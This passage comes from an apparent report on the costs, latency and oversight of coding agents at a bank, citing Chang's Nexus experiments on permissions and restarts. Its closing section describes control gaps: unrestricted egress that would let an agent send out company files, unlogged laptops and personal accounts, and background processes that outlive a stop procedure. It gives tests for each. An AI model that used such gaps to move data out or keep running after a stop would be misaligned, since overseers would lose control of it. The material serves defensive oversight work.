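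The bank's table leaves out cover outside office hours. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time staff and would cost about $67,000 a month. Few companies would pay that for coding agents. The bank could instead pay engineers to be on call and have serious alerts pause the agent automatically, or disable the agents' keys every evening.

### Speed

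Where the parts run also affects how long users wait. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first output fell by about 60% when it separated the loop from the sandbox in Managed Agents. The 95th-percentile wait, which one session in 20 exceeds, fell by more than 90%. Previously, every session had to start a container and copy the repository before the model could begin, even if the session never used them. Now the model starts at once and requests a container only when it needs one.

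This improvement came from the order of the steps, so it doesn't show whether a sandbox on the customer's own machines is faster or slower than one at Anthropic. With a self-hosted sandbox, each tool call travels between Anthropic and the customer. If that adds a tenth of a second per call and the agent makes 200 calls an hour, the developer waits an extra 20 seconds each hour.

The distance between the tools and the data can matter more. *Nexus* (Chang, 2026) presents a system that can run an agent's work in the cloud or on a machine close to the data. In one test, 20 tasks arrived a second apart, and each had two seconds to calculate fingerprints from a 16-megabyte file in 32 rounds. To meet every deadline, the cloud needed a quarter of a virtual processor when the machine holding the file did the calculation, and two virtual processors when the cloud had to fetch the file and do the calculation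 itself.

The eightfold saving applies only to cloud capacity, because the machine near the data also used processors. The saving also depended on file size. With 1-kilobyte files, a quarter of a processor was enough in either place, and in a separate test the machine near the data took about 12 milliseconds longer.

Chang also moved the whole agent, including its loop, between two host systems. All 32 runs finished. The average time difference between the hosts was at most about half a second, and neither was consistently faster. A company with huge log files or repositories should therefore run the tools next to that data, but it shouldn't expect to save time by moving the loop.

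In another *Nexus* experiment, Chang withdrew an agent's permissions after the system had accepted a request to read a file. The read went ahead, but in all six trials the system refused the write that followed. Controls like this can be slow. In a separate *Nexus* test, sending a phone command through the hosted service, with its queue and permission checks, added a median of 10.5 seconds.

Chang's other experiment tested how restarts can make an agent repeat actions. When Chang killed a worker partway through a task, its replacement repeated six writes per task, or none if the system had kept a record of completed steps. The record didn't prevent duplicates when the agent crashed after an outside service had acted but before the system had recorded the result. In that case, duplicates stopped only if the service could recognise a repeated request. A company whose agent sends payments should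 check that the payment service can do this before relying on automatic restarts.

The organisation that built the system ran all of these tests on one physical computer. The results show how the mechanisms behave, but not how long delays would be between a bank and a distant data centre.

### What a weaker local model costs

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months. The bank can't tell from that lag how many more of its tasks would fail with an open-weight model, and the number of failures determines the cost.

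Suppose each developer gives the agent eight tasks a day, or 8,000 a month across the bank, and each failure takes a developer half an hour to fix. At $100 an hour, a failure costs $50. If the closed model completes 80% of the tasks and the local model 75%, using the local model means 400 more failures a month, which cost $20,000, while the bank saves only $13,000 on tokens. On these assumptions, the local model's completion rate has to be within about three percentage points of the closed model's for the token savings to cover the extra failures, before counting the cost of servers and staff.

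The bank can measure the gap by giving both models tasks its developers have already finished. With 100 tasks per model and success rates near 80%, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 11 points. Reducing it to three points would take more than 1,000 tasks per model, although fewer would be enough if both models attempt the same ones.

For routine work, the gap may hardly matter. Chang's workflow tests used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics card, for tasks such as summarising expenses and checking inventory. The model completed all 24 runs, even though nine of its 159 decisions were invalid actions. Loops that catch such errors and let the model try again can make a weak model adequate for simple jobs. Repairing a large banking system is much harder, and these results don't show that such a model could do it.

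A fully local agent mainly suits companies whose data can't leave their own systems. They should compare the local model with having people do the work, because they can't use the strongest closed model.

### Common mistakes

Some failures are common to every arrangement, and a company can find them with cheap tests before an incident does.

If nobody is responsible for alerts, they pile up unanswered, or several people each assume someone else is dealing with them. An alert that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday is 63 hours old by 9 a.m. on Monday. For a customer of self-hosted Managed Agents, that would be far too late if the eight-hour deadline Owen describes applies. The company can test its response time by triggering a harmless alert on a Friday evening.

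Signs of unrestricted egress include destinations in the network log that nobody can explain, or having no network log at all. To test whether egress is restricted, someone should have the agent run a shell command that contacts a harmless website outside the approved list. The agent's web search tool is unsuitable for this test because it may not use the company's network. If the command succeeds, the agent could send the company's files to that site or any other.

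Laptops that don't send logs are hard to notice because a missing log triggers no alert. To find them, the company should compare the laptops that have an agent installed with those sending events, and each developer's tokens in the logs with those on the bill. A developer with many more tokens on the bill than in the logs is probably also using a machine that doesn't report. A developer with an agent installed but no tokens on the bill may be using a personal account, and Anthropic's *Zero data retention* warns that such sessions fall outside the company's agreement. Administrators can reduce the problem with central settings, which Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise* says override the rules that developers add.

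An untested stop procedure tends to fail because of small problems, such as an expired administrator password or a background program that keeps running. To test the procedure, an engineer can have an agent start a background script that writes the time to a file every five seconds. A colleague who didn't set up the test then follows the written procedure. If the file is still growing after the colleague reports that the agent has stopped, the procedure doesn't work.
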